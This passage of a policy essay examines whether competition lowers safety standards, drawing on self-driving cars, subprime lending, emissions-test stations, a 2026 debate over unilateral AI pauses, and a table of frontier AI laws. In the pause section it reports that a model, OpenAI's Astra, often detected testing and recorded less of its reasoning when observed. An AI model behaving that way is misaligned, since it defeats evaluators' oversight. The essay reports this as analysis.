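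The ranks also probably change faster than a company's attitude to risk. In the December edition, xAI was fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By July, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. If risk-taking led to market leadership, xAI should have gained ground as its grade fell. There is little sign that it did, but a few months is too short to expect a result.

The scores also don't show whether caution affects market leadership or results from it. In some of the race models, a developer cuts corners because it is behind. A leader can afford more tests and has more business to lose in a scandal. If the leaders' good safety scores result from leading, they don't show whether caution helped or hindered those companies before they took the lead.

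The largest difficulty is that competition may have made all six companies less careful than they would be alone, and a table comparing them with one another cannot detect a shared decline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, some citing their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it with a lasting one.

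Suppose one developer would test its models for six months if it had no rivals, and a less careful developer would test for three. In competition, they test for two months and one month. The careful developer has twice the computing power, so it leads the market. Anyone comparing the two might correctly conclude that recklessness does not put a company ahead, but the public could still have lost four months of the leader's testing because the reckless company was competing.

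To detect that effect, a researcher would have to observe the same company with and without a reckless competitor. This is possible in industries with many local markets, where a less careful competitor opens in only some places, but not in frontier AI, where all the rivals compete in one market.

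## Evidence from self-driving cars, mortgage lending and vehicle inspection

Mortgage lenders and vehicle inspection stations compete in many separate local markets, so economists can compare places with more competitors to places with fewer. Self-driving car companies are too few for that kind of statistical comparison, but their accidents are public, and two companies that regulators faulted over safety have left the business.

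### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her about six seconds earlier, according to preliminary federal findings reported by Fortune (2018). The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that emergency braking was needed, but automatic braking was disabled. Uber was relying on the employee behind the wheel to brake, and she was looking at her phone.

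The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that her distraction was the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the machine, and it blamed all of this on an "inadequate safety culture". The board's chairman said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). A test of selection needs judgements made before the outcome is known, and the board made this one a year before the fate of Uber's self-driving unit was known.

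Uber was also behind Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between driver interventions in Arizona, while Waymo averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The two companies tested on different roads and counted interventions differently, but the gap is very large. Uber's position fits the race models in which a developer cuts corners because it is losing.

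Lenient regulation helped Uber do so. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no permit for them, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. The NTSB later listed Arizona's weak oversight as a factor in the crash. It also asked the federal government to review automated test vehicles before companies put them on public roads, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019).

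After the crash, Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Toyota and Nvidia paused their own tests on public roads. The crash made some rivals more careful, at least for a while. Uber resumed road testing nine months later on a smaller scale. In December 2020 it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of failing to show officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators. General Motors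 stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion. It said that scaling up would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

### Waymo's lead and Tesla's challenge

Waymo expanded more slowly, opening a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and adding cities over several years. By September 1, 2026, it operated in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Figures from California's regulator show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state that month, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the company there. But *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that nearly half the miles its cars now drive carry no passenger, so the number of rides is a poor guide to profit.

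Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. This estimate is not independent, and it is imprecise because serious crashes are rare. Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

There is no sign that Waymo lowered its standards to keep up with Uber or Cruise. Waymo told the Wall Street Journal in late 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive in traffic, but by then neither company was still competing with it. This suggests that the less careful companies did not set the pace.

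But caution may not be why Waymo survived. If one of the three companies was bound to survive and caution made no difference, Waymo would still have had a one-in-three chance of being the survivor. Alphabet's funding is an obvious alternative explanation, since it continued through years of losses. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no accident comparable to Tempe, yet it closed in 2022 when its owners stopped funding it. Uber kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half years after the Tempe crash and gave it up while trying to cut its losses.

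Permits mattered too, especially for Cruise. California could take its driverless cars off the road by withdrawing a permit, without waiting for passengers to lose confidence or for a court to award damages. In the models of private failure, an accident alone puts a reckless firm out of business. Cruise closed after its accident only because a regulator intervened and its owner could afford to give the business up. A company with a more determined owner might have waited out the suspension and tried again.

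Tesla may be a better test. It began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and Elon Musk said in January 2026 that some cars had begun running without one. Tesla relies on cameras, whereas Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Cameras are cheaper, and many engineers consider the design riskier, but this is a factual dispute and Tesla may be right. Tesla has also withheld descriptions of its crashes from the federal database, calling them confidential, which makes its record hard to compare with Waymo's.

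Musk said in July 2025 that Tesla's robotaxi service could reach about half of the American population by the end of that year, but it came nowhere near that. In the San Francisco area, Tesla started with a human driver at the wheel because it lacked the permits to operate without one. If Tesla does expand quickly with cheaper cars, Waymo will face the pressure described in the argument about reckless rivals. Neither Uber's nor Cruise's self-driving program lasted long enough to apply that pressure.

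### Mortgage lenders and their new competitors

Subprime mortgages, which go to people with weak credit records, grew from 9 percent of new American mortgages in 2000 to 20 percent in 2006. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) uses more than 50 million loan applications from those years to study how lenders' standards changed. Its main measure is the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turned down, and its second is the size of loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Standards have fallen if lenders turn down a smaller share of applications, or lend more against the same income, even though borrowers are no more creditworthy.

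For each of 379 metropolitan areas, they calculated the share of applications that went to lenders that had entered the area that year, then looked at the denial rates of the lenders already there. The regression controls for house prices, incomes, unemployment, population, and the numbers of lenders and applications. It also controls for lasting differences between areas and changes common to all of them.

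Established subprime lenders turned down fewer applicants when newcomers gained market share. A 10-point increase in the newcomers' share was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in the established lenders' denial rate, which averaged 51 percent. In the prime market, for borrowers with good credit, the corresponding fall was only 0.2 points and barely significant. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues suggest that the markets differ because lenders know less about subprime borrowers than about prime ones, whose credit histories are easy to check.

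Of the evidence from the three industries, this comes closest to a direct observation of matching, because it concerns how existing firms behaved when new ones arrived. It does not show that the newcomers were reckless. Newcomers to the subprime market turned down 47 percent of applicants on average, slightly fewer than established lenders did, but that comparison does not account for differences in who applied to each group. Newcomers also borrowed more cheaply, paying about 2.7 percent interest on their liabilities compared with 2.9 percent for established lenders. A lender with lower costs can take customers from its rivals without being more willing to accept risk, and the rivals may then lower their standards to win those customers back.

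Established lenders and newcomers may also both have been responding to how easily they could sell their loans. Lenders increasingly sold loans to other financial institutions, which left someone else with the loss if a borrower stopped paying. In a separate regression, a 10-point increase in the share of loans sold within a year went with subprime denial rates that were 1.2 points lower before 2004 and 2.3 points lower from 2004 on. The regression on newcomers does not control for these sales. If easy sales attracted new lenders to an area and also made established lenders less choosy, some of the decline that appears to be due to newcomers would be due to loan sales instead.

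Another possible problem is that the applicants changed. The researchers had no credit scores, but they used applications from 2000 to predict how many people lenders would have turned down in later years under their old standards. By this measure, subprime standards still fell more where the number of lenders grew. The researchers did not use this measure in their analysis of newcomers, but they checked whether newcomers were choosing areas where lenders already turned down unusually many or few people, and found almost no correlation.

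The abstract of the journal version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (2012), links the crisis to growing demand for loans and does not mention new lenders. Lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income, which could happen even if all lenders were equally willing to take risks. The finding about new lenders therefore deserves less weight than the finding about growth.

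Even lenders with the same owner took different risks when they faced different rules. Demyanyk and Loutskina (2012), in *Mortgage Companies and Regulatory Arbitrage*, compared banks with mortgage companies that belonged to the same kind of banking group but did not face the strict rules for institutions that take deposits. The mortgage companies lent to people with lower incomes and credit scores, made larger loans relative to income and had more defaults. Differences in risk tolerance between rivals explain this poorly, because the parent groups owned both kinds of lender and could put the risky business wherever the rules were loosest. Demyanyk and Loutskina conclude that regulation could have prevented the decline in lending standards, but only if it had applied consistently.

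Reckless lending did eventually ruin many lenders. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, and many others failed or found buyers over the following two years. By then lending standards had been falling for years, and the losses spread to people and banks that had nothing to do with those loans.

### Emissions tests and customers who shop around

New York State requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state sets the price, so a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 to see whether stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars.

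Each additional inspection station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Only 7 percent of cars failed on average, so this is equivalent to turning about one in 80 failures into a pass. The first nearby rival had roughly three times that effect. Stations had 1.6 such rivals on average, and Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. Those passes could add a disproportionate amount of pollution, because the worst 1 percent of cars produce about a fifth of all emissions.

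Garages with rivals might pass more cars either because they cheat or because they do better repairs. A quirk in the test's rules helps to separate the two explanations. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after a good deal of driving. The test allowed cars from 1996 to 2000 to have two unready indicators and newer cars only one, so erasing codes was more likely to get an older car through. Better repairs would presumably have helped both groups, but an extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.254 points for the older cars and had no detectable effect on the newer ones.

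Inspection stations cheat to keep customers. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a garage earns far more from repairs than from a test that costs $11 or $27. The effect of competition also depends on whether customers will leave. Owners of luxury cars switch stations less often than other owners when there are alternatives nearby, and an extra rival did not significantly raise the pass rate for their cars.

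Bennett and colleagues also identified 442 stations, run by organizations such as police departments and utilities, that test only their own vehicles and so have no customers to lose. As expected, these stations did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. But their pass rates fell by an estimated 0.8 points or so for each neighbouring station, a much larger change than among stations open to the public. Competition cannot explain that drop, so something else about crowded areas, perhaps harder driving, must affect the results, and it might also distort the estimate for ordinary stations. The researchers say their results are not definitive evidence of cause and effect.

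### Did newcomers lead the way down?

According to *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, new stations led the "race to the bottom". Their pass rates rose by 0.293 points for each nearby rival, compared with 0.073 for established stations. But with no rival nearby, new stations were stricter, with a pass rate 0.957 points lower than that of established ones. Dividing that gap by the difference between the two increases gives 4.35, so new stations became the more lenient group only where they had at least five rivals within two blocks. Only about 6 percent of stations had that many.

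In most places, the established stations were more lenient than the new ones. They may have had more regular customers to please or more practice at cheating. This fits poorly with the idea that a reckless newcomer makes careful incumbents less careful, although it does not contradict the broader finding that competition makes stations more lenient.

The study also cannot distinguish matching, in which strict stations loosen up when they face competition, from selection, in which they close. Stations with no nearby rival were more likely to be among the strictest tenth (10.9 percent were, compared with 9.1 percent of stations with rivals). At the lenient end, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Among new stations, 40 percent stopped testing within a year and another 34 percent in the second year. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow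 individual stations before and after a rival opened nearby, and compare the pass rates of those that closed with those that survived.

### Why standards fell in two industries and not in the third

| | Self-driving cars | Subprime mortgages | Emissions tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Passengers and other road users, then the company | Borrowers, whoever holds the loans, and the wider economy | Everyone who breathes the air |
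| How soon it shows | Immediately | After months or years | Slowly, as illness with many causes |
| Whether anyone can trace it to one firm | Usually, from the car's recordings | Partly, from loan records | Rarely, except through audits |
| Whether buyers reward leniency | Seldom, as they are in the car | Yes, they want the loan | Yes, they want the pass |
| What happened | Two companies faulted over safety left; no sign that the leader matched them | Established lenders relaxed as newcomers gained share | Stations with more rivals passed more cars |

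Standards fell where customers wanted leniency and someone else bore much of the harm. Three industries are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most, because nearly all the conditions favored the same outcome within each industry. Luxury cars offer a more informative comparison. Wrongly passing one causes as much pollution as wrongly passing any other car, and the harm is just as hard to trace, but stations with more rivals were not more lenient with luxury cars. This points to the customer's readiness to leave as the condition that made the difference.

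The two statistical studies also found partial effects, whereas Polborn's basic model predicts that everyone will end up equally careless. Most stations with several rivals still failed some cars, and subprime lenders facing newcomers still turned down roughly half of their applicants. The average effects could also be small because firms fully matched rivals that were only slightly more lenient. Either way, firms in these two industries did not abandon their standards as soon as a competitor did.

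### Which of these AI development resembles

The self-driving car is the best comparison for an AI agent that works on a customer's own systems. Jensen and colleagues say that safety work on self-driving cars is partly performance work, and the same is true of these agents. A company whose agent deletes a client's files will hear about it the same day. The attack on Hugging Face was also traceable, and OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, much as Uber stopped testing after the Tempe crash.

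The comparison between self-driving cars and AI fails on scale and permission. A robotaxi company has to open one city at a time, usually with a state's approval, so an accident can stop it while it is still small. An AI developer can release a model to millions of people in a day. Robotaxi companies also have no equivalent of the AI customer who wants help with a cyberattack.

Emissions tests are a closer match for safeguards against misuse. A driver with a dirty car and a user whose request a model refuses can both go elsewhere, and both may be annoyed even when the decision is correct. As with garages, an outsider can't easily tell whether a model's higher acceptance rate reflects better judgement or lower standards. But drivers get almost nothing from an emissions test except the result, and the state fixes its price. AI companies also compete on price and capability, so a customer may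 put up with strict safeguards to get a better model, as luxury car owners put up with a failed test.

New York's vehicle inspections also show a risk in outside evaluation of AI. The state hired garages as inspectors and let car owners choose among them. If AI developers can pick their own evaluators and replace a strict one, the evaluators will face the same pressure to be lenient. Assigning evaluators at random, or having someone other than the developer choose and pay them, would remove that pressure, but giving them the access that employees have, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, does not.

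Mortgage lending resembles AI development in its timing. Lenders won customers for years before the loans went bad, and by then some people had already sold the loans or collected their bonuses. A developer might similarly gain from a hidden flaw for several generations of models before the flaw did serious damage. The finding about cheap funding also applies to AI. A developer that gets inexpensive computing power from its parent company could push rivals to shorten their tests, even if it were just as careful as they are.

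But mortgage lenders had a great deal of experience with default. They knew roughly what a bad loan cost, and by 2004 a private company was publishing the share of subprime borrowers in each area who had fallen behind. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. Lenders kept relaxing their standards even though the mortgage figures were available, so better statistics on AI incidents might not restrain developers much unless the developers also bore the losses.

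## The dispute over whether a careful developer should stop, match or keep competing

A mortgage lender with a laxer rival could lower its own standards or lose customers. An AI developer that fears its industry will cause a catastrophe can also stop building frontier models. In autumn 2026, several writers who take that danger seriously argued about whether such a developer should stop. Most of them would prefer a worldwide pause, but they disagree about what a careful company should do without one.

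### What Alexander thinks would be lost

Scott Alexander, who popularized the idea of multipolar traps, opposes the demand that careful companies stop regardless of what their rivals do. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) coined the abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He attributes three demands to its supporters: careful companies must stop, their employees must quit even if they work on safety, and careful countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, all without waiting for anyone else.

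Alexander sorts the alternatives into two plans, adapting labels from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If the world fails to agree on one, Plan C has the leading careful companies pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company allows. They use that time for safety research, with help from models just short of superintelligence, and release a superintelligent system at the last moment before the careless company would overtake them.

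Suppose the careful companies are six months ahead. If they keep competing, they have up to six months to study the most advanced models. If they close, the careless company becomes the leader, and its safety team is the one that matters. Alexander supports working for Plan A, but he thinks some campaigners would sacrifice Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A, or for no increase at all.

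His argument depends on a few months being enough. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander gave a very good version of the plan a more than 90 percent chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution within a lead of six to 12 months. Alexander explained that he had started from his 25 percent estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe and cut it by a little more than half, because a well-executed plan would go better than what he expects to happen. The 90 percent is therefore not an estimate of what researchers could achieve in six months.

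In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, no company's lead is nearly long enough to cover that time.

The companies would also have to know whether their system was safe before they released it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though its testers had been unable to judge its safety. If a company did the same with a far more capable system, keeping its lead would not have made the release any safer.

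### Irving's temporary pause

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too. The company moves the affected staff to safety and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

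The company can define the pause to suit its own projects and teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It would offer to work with other companies and governments on a stricter definition later.

A company that paused in this way would keep its researchers, its customers and most of its lead, so Alexander's main objection is much weaker here. Lifland's modelling gives a rough idea of how much a pause would slow the company. He estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Irving's pause would slow the company more because it stops more of the work. But the estimate also means that a short pause gains the world very little time unless rivals join in.

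Irving doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise that it will stop if its rivals do, even though such a promise might seem safer. To keep it, executives would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what competitors were doing and why, and he thinks companies seldom do that. His own proposal has the same difficulty, because before resuming, the company must decide whether anyone has followed its pause. A rival that kept training in secret for two months might look as if it had paused. Fixing the length of the pause in advance would avoid that judgement, but the pause would then end even if it was working.

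An older objection comes from the discussion around *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant warned that progress may partly catch up with its earlier trend once a pause ends. Powerful AI would arrive later, but the most dangerous stretch of development would pass faster. How much this matters depends on how people use the pause. Two months of safety research with today's models may be worth having even if development speeds up afterwards.

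Lifland recommends a similar sequence for a whole country. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. It would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

### Whether someone else would build it anyway

Mowshowitz, who replied two days after Alexander's post, agrees that Plan A will probably fail and that much of the remaining hope lies in carrying out Plan C well. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that SURA would damage Plan C if every careful company and employee followed it. But one more resignation or call to stop is a much smaller step, and he expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C. He adds that, given their current standard of work, the companies would very likely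 bungle Plan C.

Mowshowitz objects largely on moral grounds. He rejects the excuse that somebody else will do a harmful thing if you do not. He allows that the benefits might still outweigh the wrong, but wants people who make that calculation to admit what they are doing.

The excuse also depends on the factual claim that rivals would replace most of what a departing developer did. That is likely for computing power, because the companies that rent capacity to Anthropic could rent it to someone else. Researchers would be harder to replace if they left the industry or moved to safety work instead of joining a competitor.

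Alexander himself stresses how scarce good AI researchers are in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He calls them "nearly irreplaceable" and worth tens of millions of dollars each, so a company would have to listen if a dozen of them threatened to walk out. He wants worried employees to stay and organize. Groups at different companies could then agree to slow research, and they would face less antitrust scrutiny than executives doing the same. This is a promising way to arrange a joint pause, but the researchers' scarcity weakens the replacement argument, because if a dozen of them have that much leverage, their resignation would also slow their employer.

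Resignations can draw attention as well. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz says that public and political concern reached a tipping point when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attached to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people, so the resignation cannot account for all of the rise. But it suggests that one person's departure can raise awareness while doing little harm to a company's safety work, whereas closing the company would end that work.

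In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C comes down to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is the opposite of an asymmetric weapon. Its practical weakness is that every developer can consider itself the careful one. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken, and all five will conclude that they should widen their lead.

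Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer to Buterin. Alexander repeats that he wants a deal between all sides, but says failing to get one is no reason for the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to give up just because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether a government that had already stopped one of the two militias should reward the other or arrest its members too. Alexander's examples assume that the danger comes from the other side winning, whereas in Pace's, everyone who competes adds to the danger. Which comparison fits AI depends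 on how much risk a careful developer creates through its own models and by making its rivals hurry.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front because he thinks it can make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist, since other developers copy what it does well. He calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. This reasoning does not depend on a last-minute pause.

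According to Amodei, other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the industry. His main example is recruitment. He says rivals become more interested in a responsible practice once candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over others, but it also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so it is hard to check whether the company has done more good than harm.

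Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rivals respond to it by racing harder towards superintelligence as well as by copying its precautions. He considers those precautions badly inadequate, so he thinks the world gains too little safety in exchange for the extra speed. He also points to Amodei's remark that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not the leader. If so, Anthropic could set an example from second place and put less pressure on everyone else. Alexander's Plan C leaves much less room for this, because the careful companies need a lead they can use up.

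In 2026, rivals copied the use of outside evaluators more readily than they copied delays. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, also recommended steps on outside evaluation similar to Anthropic's. If speed is the main danger, a race to the top that spreads outside evaluation but not delays leaves most of the danger unaddressed.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic, is more cynical. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, he wrote in June that the company was pointing to the "least cautious actors" to justify rushing ahead, and that it gave up nothing by talking about the option of a pause before its stock market listing. Anthropic has since gone beyond talk by delaying a pretraining run, but Lifland estimates that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by less than a week.

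Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he does not want to give up AI's benefits. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

### Whether private and public interests conflict

The case for restraint assumes that competition makes companies go faster than is good for the public, which some people deny. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this view, a pause now would probably bring a long slump in AI, because progress depends on a surge of investment that would be difficult to restart. If that is right, a company that hurries is doing roughly what the public needs. But a slump is mainly a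 risk of a general pause, since one company's pause would leave its rivals spending as before.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the harm from too much AI regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. In Grace (2026), *Live disagreements with people around me*, she compares people who fear that a pause would last forever to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology.

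The people who run AI companies share the public's interest in avoiding human extinction, since they would die too, but they would also gain far more than an ordinary person if all went well. An executive might accept a 1 percent risk of death for a chance at enormous wealth and influence. If everyone else faces the same risk, the expected toll is about 80 million deaths, mostly among people who had no say. In a disaster short of extinction, the company would lose only what customers, courts and regulators took from it. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

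Conflicting interests don't make a race inevitable. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Grace pointed out that the side that gets ahead in an arms race can win it, whereas with AI everyone might lose to the AI. Hurrying can then be a mistake even for someone who cares only about winning. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one person may sprint for fear that another will, and break the ice under everyone. Whether hurrying makes sense depends on how much safer a slower pace is, how much one developer's care protects the others, how bad it is to come second, and how rivals react. In some cases the result is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

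### How the best choice depends on the numbers

Much of the disagreement among Alexander, Irving and Mowshowitz depends on four quantities: how much of a developer's work its rivals would replace if it left, how much its presence speeds them up, how much its safety work reduces the danger, and how likely its rivals are to copy a pause. An example with invented numbers shows how the best choice changes with these quantities.

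Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful developer keeps competing and 5 percent if all developers pause. The developer's own capability work adds 5 percentage points to the risk, but rivals would do 90 percent of that work if it left, so leaving would remove only half a point. The developer also adds 1 point by speeding up its rivals. Its safety work, including whatever rivals copy, lowers the risk by 6 points. If the developer leaves and nobody follows, the risk therefore rises to 24.5 percent (20 + 6 − 0.5 − 1).

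A pause that ends because nobody followed should have a smaller effect. If it has a fifth of the effect of leaving for good, the risk after a failed pause is 20.9 percent. The table gives the overall chance of catastrophe for each choice, allowing for the chance that rivals follow:

| Assumptions | Keep competing | Pause, then resume if nobody follows | Leave for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals replace 90% of its work and have a 2% chance of following | 20% | 20.6% | 24.1% |
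| The same, but with a 10% chance of following | 20% | 19.3% | 22.6% |
| Rivals replace half its work and have a 2% chance of following; its presence adds 3 points and its safety work removes 2 | 20% | 19.0% | 16.3% |

Alexander is right if rivals would replace nearly everything the developer gave up and almost certainly would not follow it. Raising the chance that they follow from 2 to 10 percent makes Irving's pause the best choice. With the other numbers unchanged, leaving for good beats staying only if that chance is above 23 percent, while a temporary pause beats staying if it is above about 6 percent. If the developer is harder to replace, speeds its rivals up more and contributes less to safety, it should leave even though its rivals will probably continue.

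The example assumes that rivals are as likely to follow a temporary pause as a permanent one. They might wait for a temporary pause to end instead of joining it. Or they might be more willing to join it, because they know the careful developer will start racing again if they don't.

Matching is the worst of these choices for the public. If the developer stays but abandons its safety work to keep up, the risk is 26 percent, higher than if it had left. The argument that a careful developer should stay because it improves the field therefore applies only if it keeps its precautions.

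Under a weakest-link risk, a careful developer's safety work would help only if others copied it or if the developer's AI could defend people against rivals' AI. Amodei thinks well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. But a company that says the least protected developer determines the danger cannot also count its own safeguards as a large benefit of continuing to compete.

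None of the four quantities has a reliable estimate. The chance of copying would be the easiest to learn about, because a developer could announce a pause and see whether rivals followed. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would also pause. He said "I think so" but added that the necessary coordination was hard, according to a transcript in Shapira, in *Special Report*. One company's pause would fall far short of that condition. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 are a poor guide to how he or anyone else would respond, because neither company made the length of its pause depend on whether its rivals joined.

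## Which developers the rules on frontier AI cover

A rule that binds every rival removes the advantage of being reckless. If all developers must test a model for three months, none can win customers by testing for only one. But an exempt developer gains more from a short test than it would without the rule, because its rivals can no longer shorten their own tests to match.

Polborn's model gives an idea of how much one exemption could matter. Suppose three equally capable developers compete, two with a π of 0.5 and a reckless one with a π of 2, and the other numbers are the same as in the earlier worked example. Without a rule, all three end up equally loose and the chance of catastrophe is 28 percent. A law that holds all three to a looseness of 1.83 cuts that chance to 8 percent. If the law exempts the reckless developer, that developer does best at a looseness of about 3.3, and the chance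 of catastrophe is 23 percent. The exempt developer's chance of winning, if everyone survives, rises from a third to about 62 percent.

### What the rules require

Most of these rules identify frontier developers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American lawmakers have settled on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵ for its stricter duties. As a rough guide, if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million and 10²⁵ about $14 million.

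| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Foreign developers | Open weights | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Anyone offering such a model in the EU; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; above 10²⁵, also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | Lighter duties, but only below the stricter tier | In force |
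| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶; more duties above $500m in annual revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | $1m per violation | No exemption | No exemption | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar, with faster incident reports and registration | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | Yes, if the model operates in New York | No exemption | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
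| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers above 10²⁶, in three tiers | Reports for all; audits for large developers; licensed evaluators for the largest | $1m per violation per day; $10m for defying an emergency order | Yes, if they operate in American commerce | Publishing weights can require a new report | Not passed; sponsor rewriting it |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | None | Only if they sign | No separate terms reported | Signed September 29; voluntary |

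Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed it as awaiting signature in June, and by late July the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) described it as a state statute closely related to the California and New York laws. None of the three states requires a company to have a minimum revenue to count as a "frontier developer". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the think tank CSIS, reports that the states' most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

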